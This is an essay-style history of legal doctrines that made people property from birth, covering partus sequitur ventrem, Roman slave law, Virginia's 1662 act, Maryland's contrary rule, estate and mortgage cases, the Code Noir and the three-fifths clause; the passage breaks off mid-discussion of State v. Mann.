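# Ownership of Persons from Birth: The Legal Doctrines and Their Abolition

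## What did it mean to own a person from birth?

For most of recorded history, the law in much of the world allowed some people to own others, or to claim their labour, from birth. A child belonged to an owner, or owed service to a lord or master, because of who the child's mother or father was. The harshest form was chattel slavery, which made the enslaved person movable property that an owner could sell apart from land and family. Serfdom was a hereditary status that bound a person to a lord or estate, required labour or payment, and restricted leaving. Indenture legally bound a person to serve a master for a fixed number of years. Adults usually entered it by contract, while the law imposed it on some children. Governments abolished most of these rules between the late eighteenth and the late twentieth century, though in a few places people still hold others as slaves because of their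 ancestry.

A deed from colonial Virginia illustrates how such ownership worked. On 1 November 1773, Samuel Marksberry of Amherst County divided his property among three of his children. John got the land, the horses, cows and hogs, and the household goods. The younger Samuel got a woman named Pen. His daughter Rachel got Pen's "increase from this time", meaning every child Pen would bear after that day. Marksberry and his wife kept the use of everything until they died.

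Almost fifty years later, in Kentucky, Rachel's son Lynn Banks sued the people who then held Pen's descendants. The defendants' lawyers objected that these children did not exist in 1773, and that nobody can give what he does not have. Neither side argued that Pen's children might belong to no one. In *Banks' Adm'r v. Marksberry* (1823), the Kentucky Court of Appeals did not dispute the maxim but held that it did not apply, because the absolute owner of a thing "owns all its faculties for profits or increase" and can give those away separately, as a landowner can grant future rents or the owner of a flock can grant wool that has yet to grow. Rachel's interest in each child was contingent until the child's birth, which completed her title without any further act. Banks still lost, because the judges decided that Rachel's right had gone to her widower and not to the son who administered her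 estate.

For the deed to be valid, the law had to treat Pen as property. It had to treat her capacity to bear children as part of that property, which her owner could separate from the rest so that a brother could own Pen and his sister could own Pen's children. It also had to allow a person to be owned from the first moment of life.

Marksberry's deed was not unusual. In *Laboring Women*, Morgan (2004) found the word "increase" in 4 of 48 Barbados wills that disposed of slaves in the 1650s, 13 of 138 in the 1660s and 32 of 235 in the 1670s. These wills were a minority, but births among the enslaved were few in Barbados then, so the owners were giving away children they had little reason to expect. One slaveowner, Nicholas Bochet, left his daughter a girl named Sarah "together with Issue and Increase" and instructed his executors to buy another girl of about the same age if Sarah died. *Making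 Partus* (Wulf, 2023) points out that owners wrote such clauses even in colonies where no statute gave them a woman's children. The practice lasted as long as American slavery did. In an 1854 will that came before the Supreme Court of North Carolina in *Holderby v. Holderby*, Sarah Mills left her daughter a woman named Anne, Anne's child Edmund "and her increase", along with a bed, a cupboard and a cow.

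### The powers in a title

A title is a legally recognised right of ownership. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle of separate powers, of which five matter most here: use (putting the thing to work and keeping the proceeds), sale, pledge (offering it as security for a debt), bequest, and recovery (getting a court to take it back from someone who wrongly holds it). The Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery by the exercise of such powers over a person.

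An owner could make little use of a newborn, who did no work and cost money to feed for some years, but the child still had a price. Morgan quotes a visitor to Barbados in 1654 who reported that the English there valued an enslaved child at five pounds on the day of its birth. Thomas Jefferson gave the reasoning in an 1820 letter that Wulf cites. He wrote that a woman who bore a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm, since "what she produces is an addition to the capital".

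The other powers did not depend on the child's labour, and one Arkansas lawsuit involved three of them. In 1837 James Dawson mortgaged nine men, six women and three boys to Ayres Merrill, who had backed $12,578.22 of notes for him. Four years later a sheriff sold several of them to pay a different creditor. He valued each mother and child together, at $1,000 for Phoebe and Jackson and $700 for Maria and her child. When Merrill sued, the buyers denied that Jackson was the child of any woman in the mortgage. His parentage mattered because the offspring of slaves belonged to the mother's owner, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fowler et al. v. Merrill*. The decision meant the buyers had to hand over the people they had bought or pay their value, plus a charge for their hire since the suit began.

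Courts disagreed about whether a mortgage on an enslaved woman also covered children she had later. Maryland judges decided in *Evans v. Merriken* (1836) that children born after a mortgage was made were security for the debt, as their mothers were. The Mississippi Supreme Court had ruled in *Turnbull v. Middleton* (1831) that the lender's lien did not cover children born after the borrower defaulted. The child remained enslaved whether the lender or the borrower won.

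A lord's power over a serf's child depended mostly on the land the family held, and his claim on a newborn was a claim to the next generation of tenants. *Lecture XXIV*, by an early lecturer on English law, describes villeins (the serfs of medieval England) as holding a share of the manor and owing the lord work such as carrying dung and felling timber, at his pleasure.

The master of an indentured child had a right to the child's service for a limited time. In England, according to Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), parish officers could apprentice the children of the poor until the age of twenty-four if two justices agreed. In Virginia, under the acts reprinted in *Howell v. Netherland* (1770), churchwardens bound out a white woman's child by a Black or mixed-race father, if born outside marriage, until the age of thirty-one. From 1723, a child born to a mixed-race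 or Native American woman during such a term also had to serve her master, which brought this form of indenture much closer to a hereditary condition. Indentures still expired, however, and wills could reflect this. Morgan found that a Barbados planter, Thomas Kennett, left his stepchildren two African women outright but an Irish servant only "with the time he hath to serve".

The table sets out the usual position. Local law varied, above all for serfs.

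| Power over a newborn | Chattel slavery | Serfdom | Child indenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | For life, once the child could work | Customary labour or dues, once grown | Until a fixed age, such as 24 or 31 |
| Sale | Yes, in most places even apart from the mother | Usually only with the estate, though Russian lords also sold serfs alone | Only the years still owed |
| Pledge | Yes | Usually as part of the estate | At most the years still owed |
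| Bequest | Yes, even before birth | The heir took the child with the estate | Only the years still owed |
| Recovery | Yes, the child or the child's value | Yes, the return of a runaway | Yes, until the term ended |

### Becoming a slave and being born one

Roman lawyers divided slaves into those who became slaves and those who were born slaves. The standard way to become a slave was capture in war. People could also become slaves when a dealer sold them, when they sold themselves, or when a borrower who had put up himself or a child as security failed to pay. Roman courts condemned some convicts to penal slavery, and Schermaier (2023), in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, places these convicts at the bottom of a very uneven slave population whose top included wealthy slaves of the state. He also warns against reading Atlantic slavery back into Rome, where slavery had no racial basis. England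 tried penal slavery under Edward VI, when Parliament ordered that idle vagabonds become slaves and wear an iron ring. Blackstone writes that Parliament repealed the statute two years later.

In all of these cases the owner could point to an event in the slave's own life: a lost battle, a bargain, an unpaid loan or a crime. The event might be a poor excuse, but the slave could at least dispute it by arguing that the war was unjust or the debt already paid. A newborn has done nothing, agreed to nothing and not been captured, so someone born into slavery could contest their enslavement only by proving a fact about somebody else. Wulf recounts that enslaved families in Maryland went to court to show that they descended from free women. The sociologist Orlando Patterson called slavery "social death", meaning that the slave has no kin, origin or home that counts. Captives lost these when they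 were enslaved, but the law never recognised them for a child born to a slave.

Blackstone thought that hereditary slavery had no foundation apart from capture and self-sale, and he rejected both. The captor supposedly had a right to kill his prisoner and so, having spared him, a right to keep him. Blackstone answered that a man may kill an enemy only out of absolute necessity, and that the victor's decision not to kill shows there was no such necessity. He rejected self-sale because every sale needs a price, and a slave's property passes to the master at once, so the seller gets nothing. Slavery by birth was "built on the two former rights" and had to fall with them, because capture and sale could not enslave a child if they could not enslave the parent.

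This argument is good but incomplete. It treats the parent's condition as passing to the child at birth, and disputes only whether the parent was rightly enslaved. Blackstone therefore had no need to ask why, if the parent had been rightly enslaved, for example as punishment for a terrible crime, the punishment should pass to a baby. The Kentucky judges never asked how Pen or her ancestors had become slaves. They started from Marksberry's ownership of her, which Virginia law recognised.

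### The claim in general form

Stripped of its particulars, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. I own the source.
2. Whoever owns a source owns what comes from it.
3. So I own this being.

This is an origin-based claim, meaning a claim to own a being because the claimant owned, made or paid for what it came from. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Blackstone attacks premise 1. If nobody could rightfully own Pen, nobody could own her children through her.

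Premise 2 sounds like common sense because property law routinely uses the same principle, which lawyers call accession. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill, in *Accession and Original Ownership*, finds it in rules about baby animals, growing crops and the derivative rights of intellectual property. Accession requires no act. The owner of a cow automatically owns its calf, whereas a person who claims a wild animal by first possession has to catch it. Merrill argues that this makes accession easier to administer and therefore often more efficient, though he allows that the principle may be harder to defend on other moral grounds. The same feature made accession useful to slaveowners, because it gave them a claim to a child they had no other pretext for owning.

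As a universal rule, though, premise 2 is too broad. Most things come from several sources. A child has a father as well as a mother, and somebody fed them both. By Merrill's account, the law awards the new thing to the owner of whatever existing property is most prominently connected with it. Somebody has to decide which connection counts, and Virginia's legislators chose the mother's owner. The rule also presupposes that the new thing can be owned. Nobody doubts this of a calf, but whether anyone can own a child is the whole question, and premise 2 assumes the answer without argument. English common law did not in general extend the rule for livestock to people. In *Cumberland Bank v. Baker*, a later court had to decide who was entitled to the price of a mortgaged cow's calf. It cited *Fowler v. Merrill*, the Arkansas slave case, and in the same passage quoted Blackstone's remark about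 English law that "for the most part in the human species, it disallows that maxim".

### Manumission and abolition

An owner could also give up title by manumission, which meant freeing a slave, usually by deed or will. American judges treated manumission as a way of disposing of property. In a case from Tennessee, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an owner may renounce what he owns and that only the most explicit prohibition could take this power from him, though legislatures might regulate it to keep freed people from needing public support. In 1830 the Kentucky Court of Appeals applied the same view of manumission to unborn children, reasoning that an owner who could give a woman's future children to someone else could also free them.

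The timing of a manumission could divide a family. In the Tennessee case, the children's status depended on whether their mothers, Eliza and Cynthia, were still slaves when they gave birth. If an owner promised a woman freedom at a future date, a child she bore before then could remain a slave for life. A judge in *Wood v. Humphreys* conceded that owners who made such promises rarely intended this, but held that the rule came from the policy of the law and not from anyone's presumed wishes. Wulf notes that Virginia's legislators did not settle until 1849 that when a will freed a woman, the children she bore after the owner's death were also free.

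Manumission did not change slavery as an institution. Morgan describes the 1656 will of John Copper of Barbados, which freed three people and left them ten acres "for them and their children", but also gave another man a slave.

The legal ownership of people from birth took centuries to abolish. Justinian's lawyers compiled the Roman law of slavery in the 530s, and when the Virginia jurist St George Tucker proposed gradual abolition in his *Dissertation on Slavery* (1796), he still started from Justinian's division of persons into free and slave. Serfdom spread through medieval Europe, then died out in England by about 1600 while it hardened in Russia. In 1662 the Virginia General Assembly passed *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother*, which made a child enslaved or free according to the mother's status. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and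 revolution ended slavery in Haiti in the 1790s. Britain and the United States outlawed the Atlantic slave trade in 1807. Britain passed a law to abolish slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Russia freed its privately held serfs in 1861, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981.

These dates mark different kinds of legal change. A ban on the trade prohibits shipping or buying people but leaves those already held, and their children, enslaved. Congress closed American ports to slave ships from 1808, yet the country's enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births. Abolishing the status of slave does more because courts no longer recognise anyone as a slave, so no one can legally sell, mortgage or recover a person, and a newborn has no legal owner.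 The practice may still continue. Blackstone wrote that a slave became free on landing in England, but that any right the master had acquired "by contract or the like" to lifelong service would remain unchanged. Mauritania abolished the status in 1981 but did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007.

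## Why did an enslaved woman's child belong to her owner?

Two rules gave an owner the children of the women he owned. The first, a rule of status, made an enslaved woman's child a slave, whoever the father was. The second, a rule of property, decided who owned the child, which mattered whenever more than one person had a claim on the mother. American lawyers used the same Latin phrase for both, *partus sequitur ventrem* ("the offspring follows the womb"), and sometimes argued as though either rule proved the other. The doctrine came from Roman law, where jurists had treated the two questions separately.

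### Status and ownership in Roman law

The jurist Gaius wrote in his *Institutes*, a textbook of the second century AD, that the child of a slave woman and a free man was a slave, while the child of a free woman and a slave was free. He treated this as one case of a general rule that a child took the father's status if the parents had the legal capacity to marry each other, and otherwise usually took the mother's. Slaves had no such capacity, so their children took the mother's status. The mother's status at the moment of birth determined the child's, so if an owner freed a pregnant woman before she gave birth, her child was born free.

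The Romans sometimes made exceptions to this rule. Under one statute, if a man wrongly believed that a slave woman was free and had children with her, their sons were free but their daughters belonged to her owner. The emperor Vespasian thought this anomalous and made all such children slaves. Under a decree of the Senate, a free woman who lived with someone else's slave could agree with his owner that she would stay free while her children became slaves. The emperor Hadrian ended that arrangement because he thought it unjust.

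The question of ownership arose from usufruct, the right to use another person's property and keep its fruits, usually for life. Suppose a man left his estate to his son and the usufruct of it to his widow. If the estate included a flock, the widow kept the lambs, though she had to replace sheep that died. Leading jurists of the second century BC disagreed about whether a slave woman's child was also a fruit that the widow could keep. Marcus Brutus said it was not, and his opinion prevailed, so the widow had no right to the child, not even to its use during her life.

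Under *The Institutes of Justinian*, the textbook that the emperor issued in 533, an animal's young belonged to the animal's owner by natural law. A later passage excluded a slave's child from the "fruits", or produce, of property, because it seemed absurd to count a human being among them when nature had provided all fruits for human beings.

Although the jurists' reason sounds like an argument against owning people, the child was still a slave and went to the mother's owner. The legal historian Alan Watson thinks the reason they gave was their real one, but a bad one, because the mother was human too and the widow could still hold a usufruct in her. He also thinks the results were appalling. The widow kept the mother but had no right to keep the baby and no duty to raise it, while the owner received an infant without anyone to nurse it and might well sell it or leave it to die.

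J. M. Kelly suggested a more practical motive, which David Daube reported. The son who inherited the estate would often have been the baby's father, so the rule gave him his own child. Watson finds this attractive but knows of no text that supports it. On what Daube called the academic view, a fruit was a return that property yields regularly under good management, which a slave's child was not. Peter Birks suggested that Romans found it unacceptable to breed slaves like animals, but Watson replies that they plainly did regard births as a source of slaves. Medina (2014), in *Exegese of Ulp. D. 7, 1, 68 pr.-2*, calls the justification highly controversial. All of these theories concern a dispute between two property holders. The jurists refused to compare the child to a lamb and still awarded it to an owner, so hereditary slavery did not depend on the comparison.

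Later writers nevertheless compared enslaved women's children to lambs and crops. Jennifer Morgan's article *Partus sequitur ventrem* (2018) quotes the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Spanish law code under which a slave woman's owner owns her child just as a sheep's owner owns the lamb. It also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who compared the womb to a field, where the crop belongs to the landowner even if another man sowed it. Aquinas's comparison gave a reason to assign the child to the mother's owner rather than the father, but only for those who already accepted that a woman could be owned like a field.

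### Elizabeth Key and the Virginia act of 1662

English colonists had no slave code to bring with them, and the English law of serfdom traced status through the father. Elizabeth Key's lawsuit showed how that rule could apply in a colony with slaves. She was born in Virginia around 1630 to Thomas Key, an English planter, and an African woman he claimed to own, whose name no surviving document gives. According to Brent Tarter's *Elizabeth Key* (2019), in the Dictionary of Virginia Biography, Thomas Key transferred the girl to Humphrey Higginson in 1636 for nine years, on condition that Higginson treat her well and take her with him if he went home to England. Thomas Key died soon afterwards, and Higginson left without her. In 1655 Elizabeth was still in service, and her latest master, John Mottrom, had died. The men who valued his estate listed her and her son among its "Negroes" rather than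 its servants.

Elizabeth Key sued John Mottrom's estate for her freedom. A county jury decided in her favour in January 1656, but Virginia's General Court ruled against her in March. Its reasons were lost with its records. She appealed to the General Assembly, and its committee's findings survive in *A Report of a Comittee from an Assembly* (1656). The committee thought she should be free because "the Child of a Woman slave begott by a freeman ought to bee free", because she was a Christian, and because her father had sold only nine years of her service. It sent the case back with this opinion but gave no final judgment, since nobody had appeared to argue against her. The county court freed her on 21 July 1656 and ordered the estate to compensate her for the extra years. The same day, she and William Grinsted, who had represented her and was the father of her children, announced that they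 would marry.

Any one of the committee's three reasons might have freed Key on its own, so the case was weak authority for the rule that a child's status followed the father's. It still threatened every owner's claim to a child whose father was an Englishman. In December 1662 the Virginia General Assembly noted that "some doubts have arrisen" about the children of Englishmen by Black women, and declared that children born in the colony would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". The same act doubled the fine for fornication if a Christian's partner was Black. In 1667 the assembly declared that baptism did not free a slave, which removed another of Key's grounds for freedom.

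Morgan thinks the link between Key's case and the act is self-evident, while Tarter says only that the case was probably responsible, directly or in part. The wording of the act fits her case closely, but the legislators named no one, so Tarter's caution seems right. He also records that one of Key's sons sat on a county jury in about 1686, by which time officials evidently regarded him as white. If Key had been born after 1662, she and that son would have been slaves for life.

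Historians usually describe the act as a reversal of English law, but a Virginia judge, writing in 1824, thought it only confirmed what the colonists had always done. Morgan's cases suggest how both could be right. In 1641 John Graweere, a Black servant, had to buy his child's freedom because the mother belonged to another colonist. In 1658 Mihill Gowen, a freed Black man, got his son William only because Anne Barnhouse, who owned the boy's mother, Rosa, gave him up. Nobody seems to have thought that these fathers could pass on their status. The doubts concerned the children Englishmen had with enslaved women, and the act made those children's status follow the mother's too.

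The Latin phrase *partus sequitur ventrem* does not appear in Virginia's original act. Morgan notes that an editor inserted it in 1819, which made the law look more Roman than it had when it was drafted.

### Maryland's choice of the father

Less than two years later, Maryland's legislators made a child's status follow the father's instead. An act in the Maryland General Assembly's *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly* for September 1664 required all "Negroes and other slaues" to serve for life and made their children "Slaues as their ffathers were".

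*Blacks Before the Law in Colonial Maryland* explains that the colony's lower house had asked for a law because baptised slaves were claiming their freedom under English law. The legislators also wanted to stop freeborn English women from marrying enslaved men. A woman who did so after the act passed had to serve her husband's master for as long as her husband lived, and their children were slaves. Under Virginia's rule, which gave children their mother's status, those children would have been free. Maryland then had far fewer Black women than Black men, so a rule that gave children their father's status covered the children who most concerned the legislators. Read literally, Maryland's rule also freed a white man's child by an enslaved woman.

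The act gave masters a reason to push servant women into marrying slaves, since they gained both the wife's service and the children. In 1681 the assembly set a fine of 10,000 pounds of tobacco for masters who forced such marriages, and exempted the women and their children from slavery. Lord Baltimore, the colony's proprietor, had pressed for the change to help his former servant Eleanor Butler, known as "Irish Nell", who had married a slave. The change did not keep her family out of slavery, and her descendants were still petitioning for freedom a century later. In 1692 the assembly replaced slavery for the children of mixed marriages with a term of service, and by 1770 Maryland's courts were assigning enslaved children to their mothers' owners.

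Two neighbouring tobacco colonies traced slavery through opposite parents, and each chose the parent whose status would make slaves of the children in dispute. It is hard to see either choice as recognising a natural right of the mother's owner.

### What the rule did to families

Europeans traced family through the father. After 1662 an enslaved woman's child had no legal father, and Morgan argues that the child inherited kinlessness through the mother. A white man's child by a woman he owned went "from kin to property". He might pay a fine for fornication, but he gained a slave he could sell. Southern Europe had a similar rule, but from the fourteenth century, according to Morgan, judges there began to stop owners from selling children they had reputedly fathered with enslaved women.

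Morgan argues more broadly that enslaved women understood this before any legislature wrote it into law. Isabella and Anthony, Africans enslaved in Virginia, had their son William baptised in the 1620s, which she reads as an attempt to protect him. In 1640 a Virginia court had a Black woman whipped for bearing the child of an Englishman, Robert Sweat, and ordered him to do public penance in church. She had the same owner as the mother of Graweere's child and may have been the same woman.

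None of these women left an account, so Morgan must infer what they thought from what they and the courts did. Her inference about William's baptism is convincing, because before 1667 being Christian gave a person some chance of claiming freedom. When Morgan describes what a particular woman felt as she watched a court decide her child's future, Morgan is imagining it, plausibly but without the usual evidence.

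### Which owner got the child?

Suppose an owner dies and leaves an enslaved woman to A for life, then to B. If she has a child while A is alive, the child is a slave under every system described so far except Maryland's first, where the child's status depends on the father. The remaining question is whether the child belongs to A or B.

Roman law gave the child to B, and gave A no right even to the child's labour. Virginia also gave the child to B, but only when B got the mother, so A had the use of both until then. In *Maria v. Surbaugh* (1824), Judge Green of the Supreme Court of Virginia traced this rule to more than a century of practice with widows' shares, because the statutes sent a widow's slaves to her husband's heirs when she died without mentioning children born in the meantime. Virginia's rule at least avoided the separation that troubled Watson.

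North Carolina judges also gave children born during a widow's lifetime ownership of their mother to the person who was to own the mother next. In *Erwin and others v. Kilpatrick and others*, William Erwin had left an enslaved woman named Lyd to his widow for life and then to his son John. Lyd had two children while the widow was alive. Erwin's daughters argued that the will had not disposed of these children and that the whole family should share them. Chief Justice Taylor gave both to John, calling this "a fixed rule of property" that would be mischievous to reopen. The Court of Appeals of South Carolina noted in 1824 that its judges had unanimously reached the same result.

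In Maryland the child went to A. The leading opinion is in *Somerville v. Johnson* (1770), a chancery case about the children of a woman named Priscilla. The lawyer Daniel Dulany, who wrote the opinion, quoted Justinian's passage about fruits in full but did not follow it. He wrote that Maryland had not adopted Roman law and that the supposed absurdity of treating people as fruit was "rather an indication of humanity than applicable to the condition of our slaves".

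Dulany followed an earlier Maryland decision, *Scott v. Dobson*, and reported the judges' reasons. If A had no stake in the child, A might neglect it. A had also paid for its keep and lost the mother's labour around the birth. And the testator had meant to do A a favour, which an infant that A had to feed and then hand over would turn into a loss. A person who rents livestock keeps the young for the same reason, since otherwise he pays rent for nothing. (The argument from the cost of upkeep had a long life, and the legislator James Gholson used it to defend slavery in Virginia in 1832.)

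Dulany was not persuaded. He thought A should at least hand over enough children to replace any slaves who died, just as the Roman widow had to keep up her flock, and he would have advised a different result if the question had been new. But people had bought and sold slaves relying on *Scott v. Dobson*, and he thought certainty mattered more. Later courts also kept the rule. In 1850 the High Court of Chancery of Maryland held in *Holmes vs. Mitchell* that only the legislature could change it, although the court decided *Holmes* itself differently because the will put the slaves in trust and left only the "income" for life. The Supreme Court of Maryland still called the rule settled law in 1861.

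Both A and B could say that they held the mother, so the principle that offspring follow the womb could not settle which of them owned the child. It only ruled out claims by anyone else, including the child. The courts split on the question, which was worth a good deal of money, and decided it by looking at custom, incentives, the testator's probable wishes and the need for a fixed rule.

An owner could avoid the problem by stating who was to have the children, as Samuel Marksberry did with Pen's. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld his deed using a comparison with wool, very close to the one Brutus had rejected some two thousand years earlier. The judges did recognise one limit, the English rule against tying up property for ever, which required a gift to take effect within the lifetimes of people already living, plus twenty-one years and the length of a pregnancy. An owner could still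 give away people who would be born decades after his death.

### Children born while their mother waited for freedom

The status rule and the property rule conflicted in *Maria v. Surbaugh*. A Virginian's will left a woman named Mary to his son until she turned thirty-one, when she was to be free. She had children before she became free, and they sued for their own freedom.

The slaveholder's lawyers argued that freeing Mary by will was the same as bequeathing her to herself at thirty-one, and that until then she and her children were slaves. Judge Green pointed out that, by this reasoning, Mary would own her children. The son would be her temporary owner and Mary would be the next owner, and under Virginia's rule, children born during a temporary ownership went to the next owner.

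Green avoided this result by denying that anyone can own himself. A person who did could sell himself into slavery, he reasoned, so emancipation must destroy the owner's property in a slave, not transfer it to her. The court therefore had to decide whether the children were slaves before it could apply the rules of property, and that depended on Mary's status on the day each was born, when she was still a slave. His colleague Judge Brooke agreed that *partus sequitur ventrem* was "a rule of property, not of liberty", and had no bearing on the case. If the will had given Mary to a cousin at thirty-one, the cousin would have got the children too, but because it freed her instead, they remained slaves.

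In an earlier Virginia case, *Pleasants v. Pleasants*, Chancellor Wythe and Judge Roane had held instead that a person with an assured right to future freedom was already free and merely owed service until the date arrived. On that view, Mary's children would have been born free. Green objected that the parish would then have to feed them, since their mother could not earn a living while bound to service and her former owner had no duty to support them. He also thought Virginia's statutes allowed no status between slavery and freedom except the apprenticeship of the young.

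He also drew support from the *Digest*, Justinian's collection of jurists' writings, under which the children of a woman awaiting promised freedom were born slaves. But he noted a Roman exception. If the person who was supposed to free a woman did not do so on time, a child born during the delay was still a slave, but that person had to hand the child over to the mother so that the child could become free. Mary's owner had not been late, so the exception did not help her.

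Green admitted that the result was very hard but said that the law was written that way. He had no doubt that the testator would have freed the children if he had thought of them, and that the words "and her increase" would have been enough to free them. Virginia's judges kept to the rule. In *Fulton v. Shaw* they recognised a woman as free because she was born after her mother's emancipation. In 1844 the Supreme Court of Virginia followed *Maria* again in *Ellis v. Jenny*, though Brooke conceded that people had sometimes questioned that decision.

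A will intended to free an enslaved woman's children could still fail to do so. Rachel Turner of Maryland left five people "and their increase" to her sister Sarah for life, after which they were to be free. One of them, Mill, had a son, James Cragg, in 1805 or 1806. In *Hamilton v. Cragg* (1823), the Supreme Court of Maryland accepted that Turner had meant to free such children too. But a Maryland statute allowed an owner to free by will only people who could support themselves when their freedom began, and James was at most two years old when Sarah died. The court reversed the decision that had freed him and ruled for the man who claimed him under Sarah's will.

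### Was the rule unprecedented?

On 25 March 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/250, the *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026), which condemned the enslavement of Africans as the gravest crime against humanity. The vote was 123 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and 52 abstentions. According to UN News, in *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'*, the American delegate objected, among other things, that his government recognised no legal right to reparations for acts that were lawful at the time.

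The resolution describes the Virginia principle of 1662 as creating an "unprecedented biologically inheritable status of property" through enslaved African mothers. It also describes the whole system as the first global regime to treat people and their descendants as "inheritable, alienable and perpetual property", to turn human reproduction into capital and to make racial hierarchy a principle of world order.

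The resolution's statement about Virginia is wrong as a claim about the inheritance of slavery. Gaius described the same rule about fifteen centuries earlier, and by his account Vespasian had already confirmed that a slave woman's children, both boys and girls, belonged to her owner. The *Siete Partidas* repeated the rule four centuries before Virginia's act. English colonists were also already applying it in the 1650s, when Barbados planters bequeathed women's future children. According to Morgan, Virginia's legislators were the first to put descent through the mother into an English colonial statute. A defender of the resolution could reply that the important word is "African". That reading is more accurate, but it presents race as what was new, while the resolution's wording suggests it was inheritance through the womb.

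The broader claim is stronger, though parts of it also apply to Rome, where owners sold and inherited slaves and relied on births to supply more. But Roman slavery was not racial, and the Roman rule about children came from a general principle that also covered free people. Virginia's legislators abandoned their own principle of descent to keep a particular group of children enslaved. Planters on several continents then applied the rule to millions of people, and mortgages and markets put a price on a woman's future births.

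Virginia also restricted the freeing of slaves much more than Rome did. Gaius discusses a slave woman who becomes a Roman citizen when her owner frees her and whose child is then born a citizen. In Virginia, by Green's account, an owner could free a slave between 1723 and 1782 only for "meritorious services" and with the permission of the governor and council. Under an act of 1806, a newly freed person who stayed in the state for more than twelve months lost that freedom and could be sold.

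## How could the law treat one human being as both person and property?

Lawmakers and judges usually counted slaves as persons for some purposes and as property for others. An owner could mortgage a woman and bequeath her unborn children, yet the courts that enforced his title would also try her for theft. In general, the law treated slaves as persons when they broke the law, and as property when they tried to own anything, make a contract or choose where to live.

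### The Roman slave and the peculium

Gaius discussed slaves in the book of his *Institutes* on persons, rather than the one on things, and called them human beings. *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law*, a short survey, traces this to the word *persona*, which first meant the legal role of any being with a will and later also came to mean full legal capacity. Slaves had a will but lacked that capacity, so they could not legally marry, own anything or appear in court. Anyone who injured a slave wronged the owner. A slave whose owner abandoned him remained a slave and belonged to whoever took him first.

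Romans also wanted slaves to do business for them, which property cannot normally do. Early law let a slave acquire things for his owner but not put the owner in debt, so anyone who sold to a slave on credit ran a high risk of not being paid. By the end of the Republic, the praetors (the magistrates who supervised the courts) let such creditors sue the owner. If the owner had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of the business, he owed the whole debt. Otherwise he owed no more than the value of the slave's *peculium*, the property he let the slave manage.

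The peculium was a fund that an owner left a trusted slave to manage. It could include money, livestock, houses, land and even other slaves. The owner still owned all of it and could take it back at any time, though he rarely did so unless the slave had seriously misbehaved. Suppose a slave with a peculium worth 1,000 coins bought goods for 1,500 on his own initiative and lost them at sea. The seller could recover 1,000 from the owner and no more, so the owner had something like limited liability. With his owner's agreement, a slave could also buy his freedom out of the peculium, in effect paying the owner with the owner's own money. (Some legal scholars have proposed a similar fund for AI systems.)

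Few slaves can have had much of a peculium. Schermaier points out that most worked on large estates or in places like mines and quarries, and usually died young, while the surviving evidence mostly concerns the better-off minority who served in households.

### The Code Noir

Louis XIV issued the Code Noir in March 1685 to regulate slavery in France's Caribbean colonies. Article 44, as translated in Canadian Mysteries' *The status of slaves*, reads, "We declare Slaves to be movables". Slaves therefore became part of a married couple's common property, and heirs divided them like other movable goods.

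Other articles of the Code Noir treated slaves as persons. According to *Transcription of "The Code Noir"*, an English text published by the National Park Service, owners had to have their slaves baptised. Slaves needed their owner's permission to marry, but he could not force them to marry. An owner could chain and beat slaves but not torture or mutilate them. Royal officers had to prosecute an owner who killed a slave, though they could also absolve him without a royal pardon. A creditor could not seize a husband, wife and young children and sell them separately if they had the same owner. The penalty for a slave who struck his owner in the face was death. A runaway who was gone for a month had his ears cut off. He had a hamstring cut for a second escape and was executed for a third. But no slave could be a party to a civil lawsuit.

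In a 1987 book, the philosopher Louis Sala-Molins called the Code Noir the most monstrous legal text of modern times, partly because he thought it incoherent to baptise people and also classify them as movable property. *Le Code Noir fait de l'esclave une chose* ("The Code Noir makes the slave a thing"), a chapter that disputes the claim in its title, replies that he was applying the modern idea that every human being is automatically a legal person. French jurists of the code's time did not believe this. In 1768 Robert-Joseph Pothier still reserved the word "person" for free people, among whom he included serfs, and accepted that enslaved Africans were things that people could trade. A convict who suffered "civil death" likewise lost his legal personality but remained a human being.

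This reply seems right that a legal system can separate humanity from legal capacity without contradicting itself. That doesn't mean the system had any good reason to do so, and the chapter itself describes the code as obviously morally monstrous. The code lost its force when France abolished slavery in 1848, but it was not formally repealed. The National Assembly voted unanimously to repeal it in May 2026, according to Le Nouvelliste's *178 ans après l'abolition de l'esclavage* (2026), and the Senate followed in October by 320 votes to none, according to Kommersant's *Сенат Франции отменил регулирующий рабство «Черный кодекс» XVII века* (2026).

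### The three-fifths clause

The United States Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when it fixed the state's seats in the House of Representatives and its share of direct taxes. Critics objected that if slaves were property, they should count towards taxes but not towards representation. *The Federalist 54* (1788), published under the pen name Publius and probably written by James Madison, answers them through an imaginary southerner, who argues that slaves have a "mixt character of persons and of property". He says they resemble property because a master can sell them to another master and beat them as he likes, but are also persons because the law protects their lives and limbs, even against their master, and punishes them for their own violence. In his view, the clause therefore treats a slave as "divested of two fifths of the man".

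Treating slaves as persons imposed no duty on them here, but the extra seats increased their owners' power because slaves could not vote.

The southerner concedes that people dispute the slaves' place in the count only "under the pretext that the laws have transformed the negroes into subjects of property", and that if the laws restored their rights, they would have to be counted in full. On this account, slaves were property because legislators had made them so, and legislators could undo it. Publius found parts of the southerner's reasoning a little strained but accepted the result.

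### American courts

*State v. Mann* (1829) concerned an enslaved woman named Lydia, whom John Mann of North Carolina had hired from her owner. According to Murray's *State v. Mann*, Mann whipped her for a trifling offence and, when she tried to get away, shot and badly wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, but the state's supreme court reversed the verdict.

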